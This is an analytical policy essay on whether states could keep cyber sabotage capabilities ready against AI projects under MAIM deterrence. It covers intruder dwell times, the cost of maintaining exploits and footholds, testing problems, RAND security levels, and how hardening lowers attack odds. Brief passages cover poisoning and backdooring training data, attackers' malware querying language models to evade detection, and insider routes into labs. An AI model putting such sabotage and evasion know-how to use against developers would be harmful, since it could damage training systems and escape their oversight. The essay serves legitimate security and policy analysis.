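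In break-ins that Mandiant investigated for its clients, intrusions using BRICKSTORM had lasted 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return, and Mandiant attributes it to spies with suspected links to China. They install it on routers and similar devices at the edge of the network, and on systems that run virtual machines (simulated computers). Ordinary security software can't run on most of this equipment. The intrusions had often lasted longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators often couldn't tell how the spies had got in, according to Google Cloud. When Mandiant released tools to search for the backdoor, its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, said he had "no doubt" that more organisations would find it, CyberScoop reported. He added that some of those intrusions might already be over.

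These cases show that states can keep access for years, but not how often they do. Most come from places where few people were looking for intruders: a small utility, telephone companies' routers, and devices without security software. An AI company also has devices like these, although it can afford far more people to watch them.

### Presence and readiness to sabotage

The Massachusetts intruders were inside the utility's network for about 300 days without being able to sabotage much. They entered through a firewall flaw that had been public for a year, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a news article on the case. But the utility had separated its office network from its operational one, which kept them out of the operational network. They could read about the equipment but probably could not have switched it off.

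To be ready for sabotage, an intruder needs to reach the systems that matter and keep enough permissions to control them. In an AI project, these systems would include the software that schedules training jobs and the storage that holds the checkpoints. Reaching them means moving between machines and collecting passwords, and each step gives defenders another chance to notice. For example, according to Mandiant, all modern security software treats copying the main password database from a company's central login server as a warning sign. Some spies have avoided this alarm by copying the whole virtual machine instead, so greater skill reduces the risk of detection but doesn't eliminate it.

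The Triton intruders went unnoticed at the Saudi petrochemical company for years, until their code disturbed the plant's safety controllers. They could have spied from the office network indefinitely without touching those controllers, but to prepare for sabotage they had to test their code on them.

An attacker who wants to stay ready must also go back regularly to confirm that the passwords still work and the target hasn't changed. Suppose that each visit has a 1% chance of giving the foothold away, and that the visits are independent. With *n* visits a year, the chance of getting through the year unnoticed is

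S = 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 89% with a visit every month, 59% with one every week and under 3% with one every day. The 1% is only an illustration, and a skilled intruder might do much better. But an attacker that visits less often takes longer to notice that its access has failed. If it checks every three months and the access fails at a random moment, it will find out about six weeks later on average. That is a long time if the threat is supposed to work within days of a rival's crossing the threshold.

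### Access that ends by accident

Ordinary maintenance can end access without anyone suspecting an intruder. An intruder can lose access when a company replaces its routers, moves a service to another cloud provider or closes a former employee's account. Mandiant describes one group that stayed hidden for years partly by deleting its malware files from disk and running the malware only in memory, on machines that their owners seldom restarted. A restart would have removed the malware, and the group would then have needed another way in.

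Stolen passwords also expire. US agencies found that Volt Typhoon had copied one victim's password database twice within nine months, and they thought the group made repeat copies like this to keep its list of working accounts current. Copying the database again protects the intruder against routine password changes but adds another step that defenders could easily notice.

AI companies probably change their networks faster than utilities do. They keep building data centres, and the cluster that trains the next model may not exist yet when an attacker first gets in. Hidden access to last year's cluster could survive and still be useless. Access to the accounts of engineers who manage all the clusters would stay useful for longer, since those accounts would normally be extended to the new machines, but the company has more reason to watch them closely.

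Dwell-time data hardly capture footholds lost to maintenance. If maintenance removes a foothold that nobody ever detects, it never enters the data. If investigators find traces of it later, they may be unable to tell when the intruder last had working access. The data therefore miss some footholds that have lasted much longer than any known case and others that were lost unnoticed after a few weeks, so the gaps don't all favour the attacker.

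### Whether AI is catching intruders sooner

AI should in principle help defenders find intruders who behave like staff. Mandiant says that catching them depends on distinguishing an administrator's normal work from an attacker's use of the same tools, and a model can compare far more logins than an analyst could read. Published dwell times don't yet show this effect. In 2025 victims found 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before, but the median time they took fell only from ten days to nine, and the median dwell time for all intrusions rose. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the shorter edition for executives, calls AI a "force multiplier" for defenders but doesn't measure how much sooner it helps them find intruders.

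Other security firms report clearer declines. *Detection at dusk* (2025), an article by the conference organiser Black Hat Middle East and Africa, collects several of their figures. In cases handled by Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks, the median time intruders went undetected was 26.5 days in 2021, 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024. Sophos reported a median of seven days in cases that victims called it in to investigate, or 11.5 days excluding ransomware. The median fell to two days when Sophos added customers whose networks it monitors continuously.

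The Sophos comparison suggests that constant monitoring makes a large difference, although customers who pay for it may also be more careful in other ways. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Most of the decline in Unit 42's figures also came before 2025, and the growth of ransomware could explain part of it, as with Mandiant's figures.

AI can't analyse activity that nobody has recorded, either. The BRICKSTORM intruders chose devices that ran no security software, and the organisations they targeted often deleted their logs after three months, so a better model would have had little data to analyse. Attackers are also using AI. Mandiant has found malware that queries a language model while it runs to help it avoid detection.

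These figures describe intrusions investigated up to the end of 2025, before the large advances in hacking ability that AI models made in 2026. The AI Security Institute's tests don't show how long hidden access would last now, because nobody in them was looking for intruders. The evidence is too thin to estimate that time, but a company that records nearly everything on its network, and has a leading model to read the records, will probably find intruders sooner than Mandiant's typical client does.

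### The chance that access lasts a year

The espionage median gives a starting point. If the risk of detection is the same every day, half of all footholds survive 122 days, and the chance of surviving a year is

S = 2^(−365/122)

or about 13%. The same assumption applied to the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days gives about 40%. Neither figure allows for intrusions that nobody detects or for access that ends by accident.

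Suppose that defenders never detect a share *u* of state intrusions, that the rest follow the espionage median, and that routine changes end a fifth of all footholds each year. The yearly survival rate is then

S = 0.8 × (u + (1 − u) × 0.13)

| Share never detected | Chance of escaping detection for a year | Chance that access also survives routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 10% |
| A quarter | 34% | 28% |
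| Half | 56% | 45% |

The result depends mostly on *u*, which nobody outside the attacking agencies knows. A range of about 10% to 50% is defensible for a quiet foothold in a well-defended network. For access deep enough for sabotage, the weekly visits in the earlier illustration would lower the range to roughly 6% to 30%.

An attacker can improve its chances of keeping access by maintaining several footholds. If two footholds each have a 30% chance of lasting the year and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 51%. The failures often won't be independent, because a company that finds one intruder usually searches for others, and a change of login system can end all the footholds at once.

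An attacker that loses access can also break in again. Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients with their permission to test their defenses, typically reach their objectives in five to seven days. If the risk of losing a foothold is constant over time, a median survival of 122 days implies an average of 176 days. A state that could always replace a lost foothold in a week would then have access about 96% of the time, and one that needed three months would have access about 66% of the time. Replacement is likely to take closer to three months when the target has just discovered an intruder, and the attacker would still have to work its way back to the systems it wanted to sabotage.

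All these estimates rest on weak evidence. The 122-day median comes from one company's clients, few of whom were as well defended as a leading AI project should be. The allowance for routine changes is a guess. No public study has tracked a state's footholds from the day it gained them, as RAND did with exploits, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

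## What it costs to keep a capability ready

A state that keeps losing exploits and footholds can still have an attack ready most of the time if it replaces them quickly enough. This requires a permanent staff working on the target every week, including in years when nobody intends to attack it. In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's hacking operations, adopted the view that constant activity like this is the main source of security in cyberspace and that stored weapons add little. Public figures show roughly what the whole American effort costs. Nobody has published the cost of keeping an attack on one AI company ready, but simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate.

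### Persistent engagement

Cyber Command announced its approach in a brief statement in February 2018 and published a 12-page "Command Vision" on 23 March, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The approach became known as persistent engagement. Its main theorists are the political scientists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, and the command consulted Harknett on it.

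Their argument starts from the fact that rivals share the same networks, which keeps each side's computers within the other's reach and the two sides in constant contact. Software and settings also change constantly, and each change closes some ways in and opens others. A state that waits for a crisis will find its old ways in closed, while its rivals have been finding new ones. The three theorists conclude that a state becomes secure by continually finding and using openings before its rivals do. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, serve their purpose only as long as nobody uses them.

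This theory fits badly with MAIM, which relies on a threat that the attacker would prefer never to carry out. The Pentagon moved towards the theorists' position in its 2023 cyber strategy, which concluded that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used on their own do little to deter anyone. But Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett were writing mostly about acts short of armed attack, such as the theft of trade secrets. Their theory gives a state good reason to doubt that a stored cyber weapon will work when needed, but it is much less informative about whether a rival would fear one.

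In October 2012, President Obama ordered agencies to identify potential targets of national importance and to establish and maintain the means of attacking them. The order was part of the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive better known as PPD-20, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It includes a warning that developing and sustaining these capabilities may take "considerable time and effort" if access and tools for the particular target don't already exist.

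PPD-20 also required the president's approval for any operation likely to have serious consequences, such as deaths or major economic damage. President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018, and a White House official later called its replacement much quicker, WorkScoop reports. Faster approval shortens the time between a rival crossing the threshold and the attack, but it doesn't make the tools last longer.

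The latest reforms seem to keep persistent engagement and change how the command gets its people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the current plan, Cybercom 2.0, in November 2025. Officials say it is meant to deny adversaries freedom of manoeuvre, which is close to the thinking of 2018 (GovCIO's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to 'Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver'*). The plan gives the command more say over its forces' training, equipment and use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*. New Kerala's *Pentagon Unveils 'Cyber Command 2.0' to Counter China, Russia with AI* lists retention bonuses, specialised teams and work schedules that reduce burnout among its main features.

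Under the plan, the army, navy and other services would still supply the personnel, and a critic writing in Lawfare thinks many of its supporters overlook its flaws. Congress is also considering a separate cyber service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). On a press call held by the Washington think tank FDD, *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), Mark Montgomery described "12 years of force generation struggle", using the military's term for recruiting, training and equipping units. If the United States, the richest cyber power, has struggled with this for so long, other states probably can't solve it just by spending more.

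Britain puts more emphasis on what its adversaries believe. The armed forces and the intelligence agency GCHQ set up the National Cyber Force in 2020, and in 2023 the force described its approach as the "doctrine of cognitive effect". It uses mostly covert operations to confuse adversaries or make them lose confidence in their information and technology. Such an operation against an AI project might try to make the engineers distrust their training runs. It would need much the same hidden access as an attack that deleted their files, so the British approach would not make that access any easier to keep.

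### What a state has to maintain

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) summarizes Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*, which divides a military cyber force into five elements. The table gives examples of what each element includes and how it deteriorates.

| Element | What it includes | How it deteriorates |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hackers, developers, testers, linguists, lawyers, specialists in the target | Skills fade; staff resign or move to other posts |
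| Exploits | Zero-days, and known flaws that the target hasn't patched | Makers and users fix the flaws |
| Tools | Malware and the programs that control it | Security products learn to recognise them; the target's systems change |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web domains, maps of networks, practice ranges | Investigators expose the servers; maps and ranges fall out of date |
| Organisation | Legal authority, planning, cooperation with intelligence agencies | Agencies' priorities diverge |

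Smeets considers people the most important element of a cyber capability. An operation needs many people who never write code. Lawyers, for example, helped write the mission checklist for Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet. Other staff choose targets, assess the risk to bystanders or predict how the people in the target network will react. A state that wanted to sabotage an AI project would also need engineers who understand large training clusters, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

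Such a group is hard to keep capable if it has nothing to do. Smeets told Hear This Idea that a unit might be unable to repeat an impressive operation ten years later, even with the same people. He thinks Britain's joint force partly solves this problem, because regular missions let the staff improve their skills and give them a reason to stay. The Dutch cyber command, by contrast, had never deployed independently. Staff also move on. Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, saw its rapid rotation of personnel as a major problem, according to Federal News Network's *Nakasone wants to see 'bold move forward' with CYBERCOM 2.0*.

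Zero-days probably account for less of the cost than people often assume. Smeets cites an estimate by Jason Healey that the US government was keeping only dozens of new ones a year in 2015 and 2016. Rob Joyce, who then led the National Security Agency's hacking unit, said persistence was enough to get into any large network without zero-days.

Persistence in turn depends on up-to-date records. GCHQ kept a database of computers belonging to the engineers and administrators who run networks around the world, because these people have access to so many other systems. It worked its way into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011. An attacker would want a similar list of the people who manage an AI company's clusters, and would have to update it often if the company were hiring fast.

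### Budgets and staff

The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for all cyber activities in the 2025 fiscal year, much of it to protect its own networks. Cyber Command's main force, the Cyber Mission Force, took five years to bring its original 133 teams up to standard, finishing in 2018. The plan called for about 6,200 people, or about 47 per team. Of the 133 teams, 68 were protection teams that defend the military's own networks. That left 65 teams, or about 3,000 people, for everything else, including support.

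These totals don't show how many people work on any one target. They also leave out the intelligence agencies, which do much of the work of getting into foreign networks and keep most of their spending on it secret. Much of the money also pays for things that serve many operations, such as cyber ranges for practice. Smeets told Hear This Idea that European states typically spend a few million on a range, while the US Army was investing a billion in one. He considers such spending one of the better public signs of what a force can do.

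The closest public figure for a capability held against a single adversary comes from Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable infrastructure across Iran if negotiations over its nuclear programme failed. The United States never carried it out. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the planning at its height had involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and tens of millions of dollars, and included placing hidden software in Iranian networks. An AI company is a far smaller target than a country's infrastructure, so keeping an attack ready against one should take fewer people. But Iran's power grid and telephone exchanges presumably changed much more slowly than an AI company's clusters do, so more of the work would have stayed useful from one year to the next.

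Servers and web domains cost little by comparison. Smeets reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent just over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

### How many capabilities have to be in development

The number of capabilities a state has ready depends on how many it finishes each year and how long they last:

ready = new capabilities per year × average life in years

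To have five ready on average, a state needs about 3.3 new ones a year if each lasts 18 months, or ten a year if each lasts six months. The number in development at any time follows in the same way:

in development = new capabilities per year × lead time in years

The table gives the results for a state that wants to keep five capabilities ready. A lead time of two years is in the middle of the range for an unfamiliar, well-maintained target. AI or earlier experience with the same target might make the shorter lead times possible.

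| Average life | New ones needed per year | In development if each takes two years | If each takes six months | If each takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.3 | about 7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.8 |

Five may seem more than anyone needs to stop one project. But five is an average, and the number that work on a given day goes up and down. If capabilities arrive and fail at random, and independently of each other, the chance of having none is

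P(none) = e⁻ᵐ

where *m* is the average number ready. A state that averages one has nothing ready 37% of the time. With an average of three this falls to 5%, and with five to under 1%.

If a common-cause failure, such as a change of login system, disabled all five capabilities at once, the state would have to wait until the next one was finished. If it finishes ten a year, the average wait is about five weeks, and if it finishes 3.3 a year, the wait is nearly 16. So a state whose capabilities expire quickly pays for a larger programme but also recovers sooner, unless the same change has also disabled the unfinished ones.

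Six months may be a more realistic lifetime for a cyber tool. In a 2019 interview, Nakasone compared cyber tools with guided bombs, which he expected to stay useful for five to 15 years. "Our capabilities rarely last six months, let alone six years," he said, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (2021). Cyber Command uses many of its tools regularly, so some of the ones he meant may have expired because victims discovered them in use, and an unused tool could last longer.

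The estimates for exploits and access nevertheless point to a similar figure. A chain of four exploits lasts about 21 months on average at RAND's rate, and a foothold lasts 176 days if it is as likely to be detected as in a typical espionage case. If losing either one disables the capability, the combined failure rate is about 2.7 a year, so the capability lasts four and a half months on average. This figure is rough because AI bug-finding and routine changes to the target would shorten it, while counting intruders who are never detected would lengthen it.

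A state that loses a capability every few months doesn't have to start from scratch each time. When a stolen password expires, the state can still use its payload and its knowledge of the cluster, and it may need only days to get a new password. The right-hand column of the table is the better guide for losses of this kind. The two-year column applies when the company moves its training to a new kind of cluster, or when the state targets another company.

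Some projects will fail before they produce anything usable. If half fail late in development, a state has to run twice as many, which raises the figures in the two-year column from 7 and 20 to about 13 and 40. If each project occupies an average American team of 47 people, 20 projects would take up nearly a third of the 65 teams that don't defend the military's own networks, and 40 would take up more than 60%. On these assumptions, the United States could maintain such a programme against one AI company but not against several, and a country with a much smaller force could hardly maintain it at all. If AI cut the lead time to a month, even a small force could manage the development work, though it would still have to keep its access.

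### Testing

A trial on the real target might reveal the attacker, so developers have to test on replicas, which go out of date. Suppose an AI company makes a change that matters to the attack every six months on average, at unpredictable times. A replica built from three-month-old intelligence then has a 61% chance of still matching the company's systems, and one built from year-old intelligence has a 14% chance.

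The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has criticised the testing of offensive cyber tools for years. Its review for the 2016 fiscal year, *Cybersecurity*, reports that US military commands often had little confidence in these tools because the developers had not tested them realistically. DOT&E sponsored several better tests that year, which were quick and cheap and exposed serious problems that limited laboratory tests had missed.

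Four years later the office still found realistic testing too rare and too lax to assure commanders that the tools would work. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* lists the obstacles. Testers lacked access to advanced expertise and to intelligence about the targets and their defences. The teams that play the enemy could not yet imitate an adversary nearly as capable as the United States, and there were too few test ranges for attacks delivered by radio. The office assessed or watched seven offensive cyber events in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic reduced testing of all kinds. The year before, it covered more than a dozen, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon weapons tester hones in on cyber tools* (2020). If capabilities last about six months, many must expire without any independent test.

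The most recent findings concern the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which combines Cyber Command's tools with its training and command systems. DOT&E had expected dedicated testing of the whole architecture to begin in fiscal 2025, but none took place that year. *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that there was too little data for even a preliminary judgement of how well the architecture works. Outsiders may find it harder to follow future findings because, according to the watchdog group POGO, the Pentagon has removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website.

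Planners can also estimate an attack's effects with software. ITEA's *Cyber2023 Pocket Guide* (2023) describes COLE, at the time the only accredited American tool of this kind. Users enter intelligence about the target's network, including how uncertain each item is, and COLE models what the attack would do. The estimate can't be better than the intelligence, and the target data needs the same updating as a physical replica. DOT&E insists in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that military simulations in general need continuous verification.

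None of this proves that American cyber weapons don't work. Cyber Command may run good tests in secret, and regular use also tests some tools. But Smeets told Hear This Idea that while some generals thought the operations against the Islamic State highly effective, Ash Carter, the defence secretary at the time, complained that the military had offered few options and that these often achieved little. A head of government should be wary of confident predictions about a future operation when even people who had seen the secret evidence disagreed about how well this one worked.

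### Exposure and alarm

Persistent engagement is one answer to the testing problem, since people who hack into foreign networks every day soon learn what works. Critics say it also reveals the tools and provokes other countries. An early commentary in The Cipher Brief accepted Cyber Command's diagnosis but objected that the command's 2018 vision ignored many of the risks, including those of operating in the networks of potentially friendly countries. When investigators find one operation, they can look for the same code or servers elsewhere, so a careless intrusion into a ministry could make the attacker lose its foothold in an AI company.

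States can limit the damage by keeping their best tools apart from their everyday ones. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the leading agencies use the simplest technique that will work and turn to better ones only when they have to. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked it with many crude, expendable wipers. In October 2025, thirty experts at a meeting held by Dartmouth ISTS, a research institute, concluded that the United States needs both expensive capabilities that it protects and cheap ones that it can lose.

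This answer is only partly convincing, because it brings back the problem that constant activity was supposed to solve. Operators have the least experience with the tools their state protects most carefully, and everyday operations give them little practice in what MAIM requires. Smeets considers it fairly easy to hack something when the time and exact effect don't matter, but hard to achieve a particular effect on a particular target at a set time. An operator can therefore spend years on easy intrusions and still be unprepared to stop a particular training run on short notice.

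Constant activity therefore helps mainly with the parts of a capability that serve every target, such as staff, servers and procedures. It maintains a foothold in an AI company only if some of the activity takes place inside that company, where the objection about alarm is strongest. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, so a company that discovers an intruder can't easily tell which it has found. A government that has threatened sabotage should expect the rival to assume that any intruder is a saboteur, remove it and rebuild whatever it had reached.

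## How hardening an AI project lowers the odds of success

Even a state that maintains its exploits, footholds and staff can fail if the target becomes harder to attack. In late 2026 the leading American AI companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state, so a state that attacked one now would have a good chance of getting in. That chance will probably fall as a project approaches the threshold, because security planners intend their strongest protections for that stage, and a company that discovered an attack earlier would have a reason to add them sooner.

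### What an AI project exposes

Large data centres are very hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a study in which researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory made estimates for eleven AI data centres in the United States and China. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Any server rack that uses more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so an attacker can shut down its chips by stopping the coolant pumps.

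The software is a more direct target, especially the programs that schedule training jobs, the storage that holds checkpoints, and the accounts of the engineers who manage them. Much of it runs on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power. Training runs are vulnerable to sabotage in the same way, since anyone who can shut down the supplier's machines can halt a run.

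Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. Help Net Security cites research finding that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), developers use so much outside data and so many ready-made models that no single organisation can fully check them.

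Hardening the company's network doesn't stop data poisoning, because the attacker never has to enter the network. But poisoned data is a poor way to carry out MAIM's threat. The attacker has to plant it before the model trains on it, and can't easily choose when it takes effect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney mentions an easier option. A state could merely claim to have planted a backdoor, and the rival might then stop trusting its own models with sensitive work.

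Attackers can also get in through a project's staff. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

The attackers at Natanz could rely on knowledge several years old because the plant's basic equipment had changed little. The Ukrainian electricity company that Sandworm hit in October 2022 was still running outdated control software. An AI company constantly rewrites its training software and buys new chips as they appear, so much of what an attacker learns about the code can be out of date within months. It also has enough engineers to patch most of its servers within days.

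Buildings, power supplies and cooling change more slowly than code. Companies must plan facilities and hardware years in advance, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI projects against the most capable states. An attacker's knowledge of the cooling system should therefore stay accurate longer than its knowledge of the code, at least until training moves to a new site.

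### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual measure of AI companies' security. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
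|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security, multifactor login | – |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Frequent updates, outside security reviews | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access to weights, constant penetration testing | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
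| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

The difference between the top two levels matters for MAIM because only level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the leading cyber powers, and stopping a rival from building superintelligence would surely be one of those. Level 4 is meant for operations that these powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. RAND assumes that level 5 attackers may have large numbers of zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the original plan for US Cyber Command's main force, about three times as many people would have worked on tasks other than defending the military's own networks.

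A simple calculation illustrates the effect of adding layers. If an attacker gets through each layer with probability *p*, and the layers are independent, its chance of getting through *n* layers is

P = pⁿ

If layers of defense were independent, an attacker that beats each one 80% of the time would get through two layers 64% of the time, four 41% and eight 17%. The 80% is illustrative, and real layers are rarely independent, because one administrator's account may open several of them.

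In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Theft and sabotage

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, and its report explicitly leaves damage and disruption to other work. A thief must get terabytes of data out of the network, whereas a saboteur may only need to get a short command in. Some protections therefore work much better against one than the other.

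| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Large | Almost none |
| Encrypted weights | Large | Small, since an intruder can still delete the files |
| Two people must approve sensitive actions | Large | Large if the rule covers deleting checkpoints and stopping jobs |
| Only approved programs may run | Large | Large |
| Isolated network | Large | Large if it includes the power and cooling controls |
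| Vetting of staff and suppliers | Large | Large |
| Screening of training data | Small | Makes poisoning harder |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect its weights, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Limits on outgoing bandwidth and on storage locations mainly hinder thieves. Dividing the network into segments and allowing only approved programs to run would also hinder saboteurs. So would making privileged cloud users log in again every hour, because an intruder who hijacked a session would soon lose it. Anthropic has withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

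The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers sabotage as well as theft. It calls for a network with no outside connection, containing inner enclaves where the machines that hold the weights can run only tested and signed code. It sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access, and even those in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. Stuxnet showed that an isolated network can be breached, but the attackers needed an insider and years of work. The draft also requires companies to screen outside data for poisoning, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

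Protection against theft can also make a project easier to disrupt. The draft requires each enclave to be in a single building and staff to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A company that followed these rules would have much safer weights, but one missile or a long power failure could stop its work. RAND's level 5 also puts security above availability. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so the damage from a successful attack might take longer to repair.

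### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) puts both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

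Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic conceded in its August report that sophisticated insiders, and states that attack with new chains of zero-days, are outside the scope of its current protections, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly level 3.

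Outsiders can't be certain of any of these ratings, because they lack reliable ways to check what developers claim about their security (Brundage et al., 2026). The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic also provide little information about Chinese developers, which an American threat would target.

Two incidents in 2026 fit the low ratings. In March, Anthropic's publishing system exposed documents about an unreleased model because it made files public by default, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. These cases are weaker evidence that outsiders can sabotage a project than that they can get in, because an intruder in an office system still has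 to reach the machines that run the training.

Both industry and outside groups want better protection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. The task force behind the level 5 draft wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its work.

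The task force's main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research, which is also when states are meant to act under MAIM. If the plan succeeds, a state that waits until then will face the strongest defences, but the plan may well not succeed in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, companies will likely automate AI research before they reach level 5. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, has proposed a national programme to reach level 5 sooner and to protect AI systems from sabotage as well as theft (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

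### How much of the exposure will last

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Data centres are too large and produce too much heat to build underground easily, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". Powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time that a company needs to compete.

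The point about size and heat mostly concerns missiles, but the one about lax security has held up well. Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that strong security slows a project down. RAND says that security level 4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and a company that accepts them while its competitors don't may fall behind.

How much a company will sacrifice for security depends on how threatened it feels. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more than they do now. Strong security currently requires immediate sacrifices to guard against a hypothetical attack, but a real attack would make companies more willing to make them.

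### What a discovered attack sets off

A company can contain an intrusion very quickly once it learns of it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks, but that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't take any model weights or reach the company's core networks. This case suggests that an intruder may go unnoticed for weeks but have very little time to act once discovered.

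A company that found a state's hacking tools near its training cluster would probably go much further. It could cut the cluster off from the internet, replace every password and rebuild the machines the intruder had reached.

Screening staff takes longer, but it has already begun in response to spying. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, links AI companies' concern about spying to cases such as a bugged meeting room at OpenAI. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. Meta's most advanced AI laboratory is in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Companies would probably tighten security further in response to sabotage.

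Government help is less certain. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese AI companies were copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Another RAND report considers stronger measures, including government-enforced security standards and closer intelligence sharing. But CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that American companies mostly don't have to cooperate with the government, and that CISA has no clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for level 5 without government involvement. An attack on a leading AI company could quickly settle some of these arguments.

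Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states start with mild sabotage and move up the MAIM ladder gradually, so that the rival understands how seriously they take its project. But each mild attack that the rival discovers also shows it a weakness in its security. If the rival isolates its cluster after the first attack, the next cyberattack is less likely to work, and the threatening state may be left with only a physical strike.

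### Whether projects should stay open to sabotage

For this reason, supporters of MAIM have some interest in keeping AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state hardens its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, it will confirm its "belligerent intentions" to other states.

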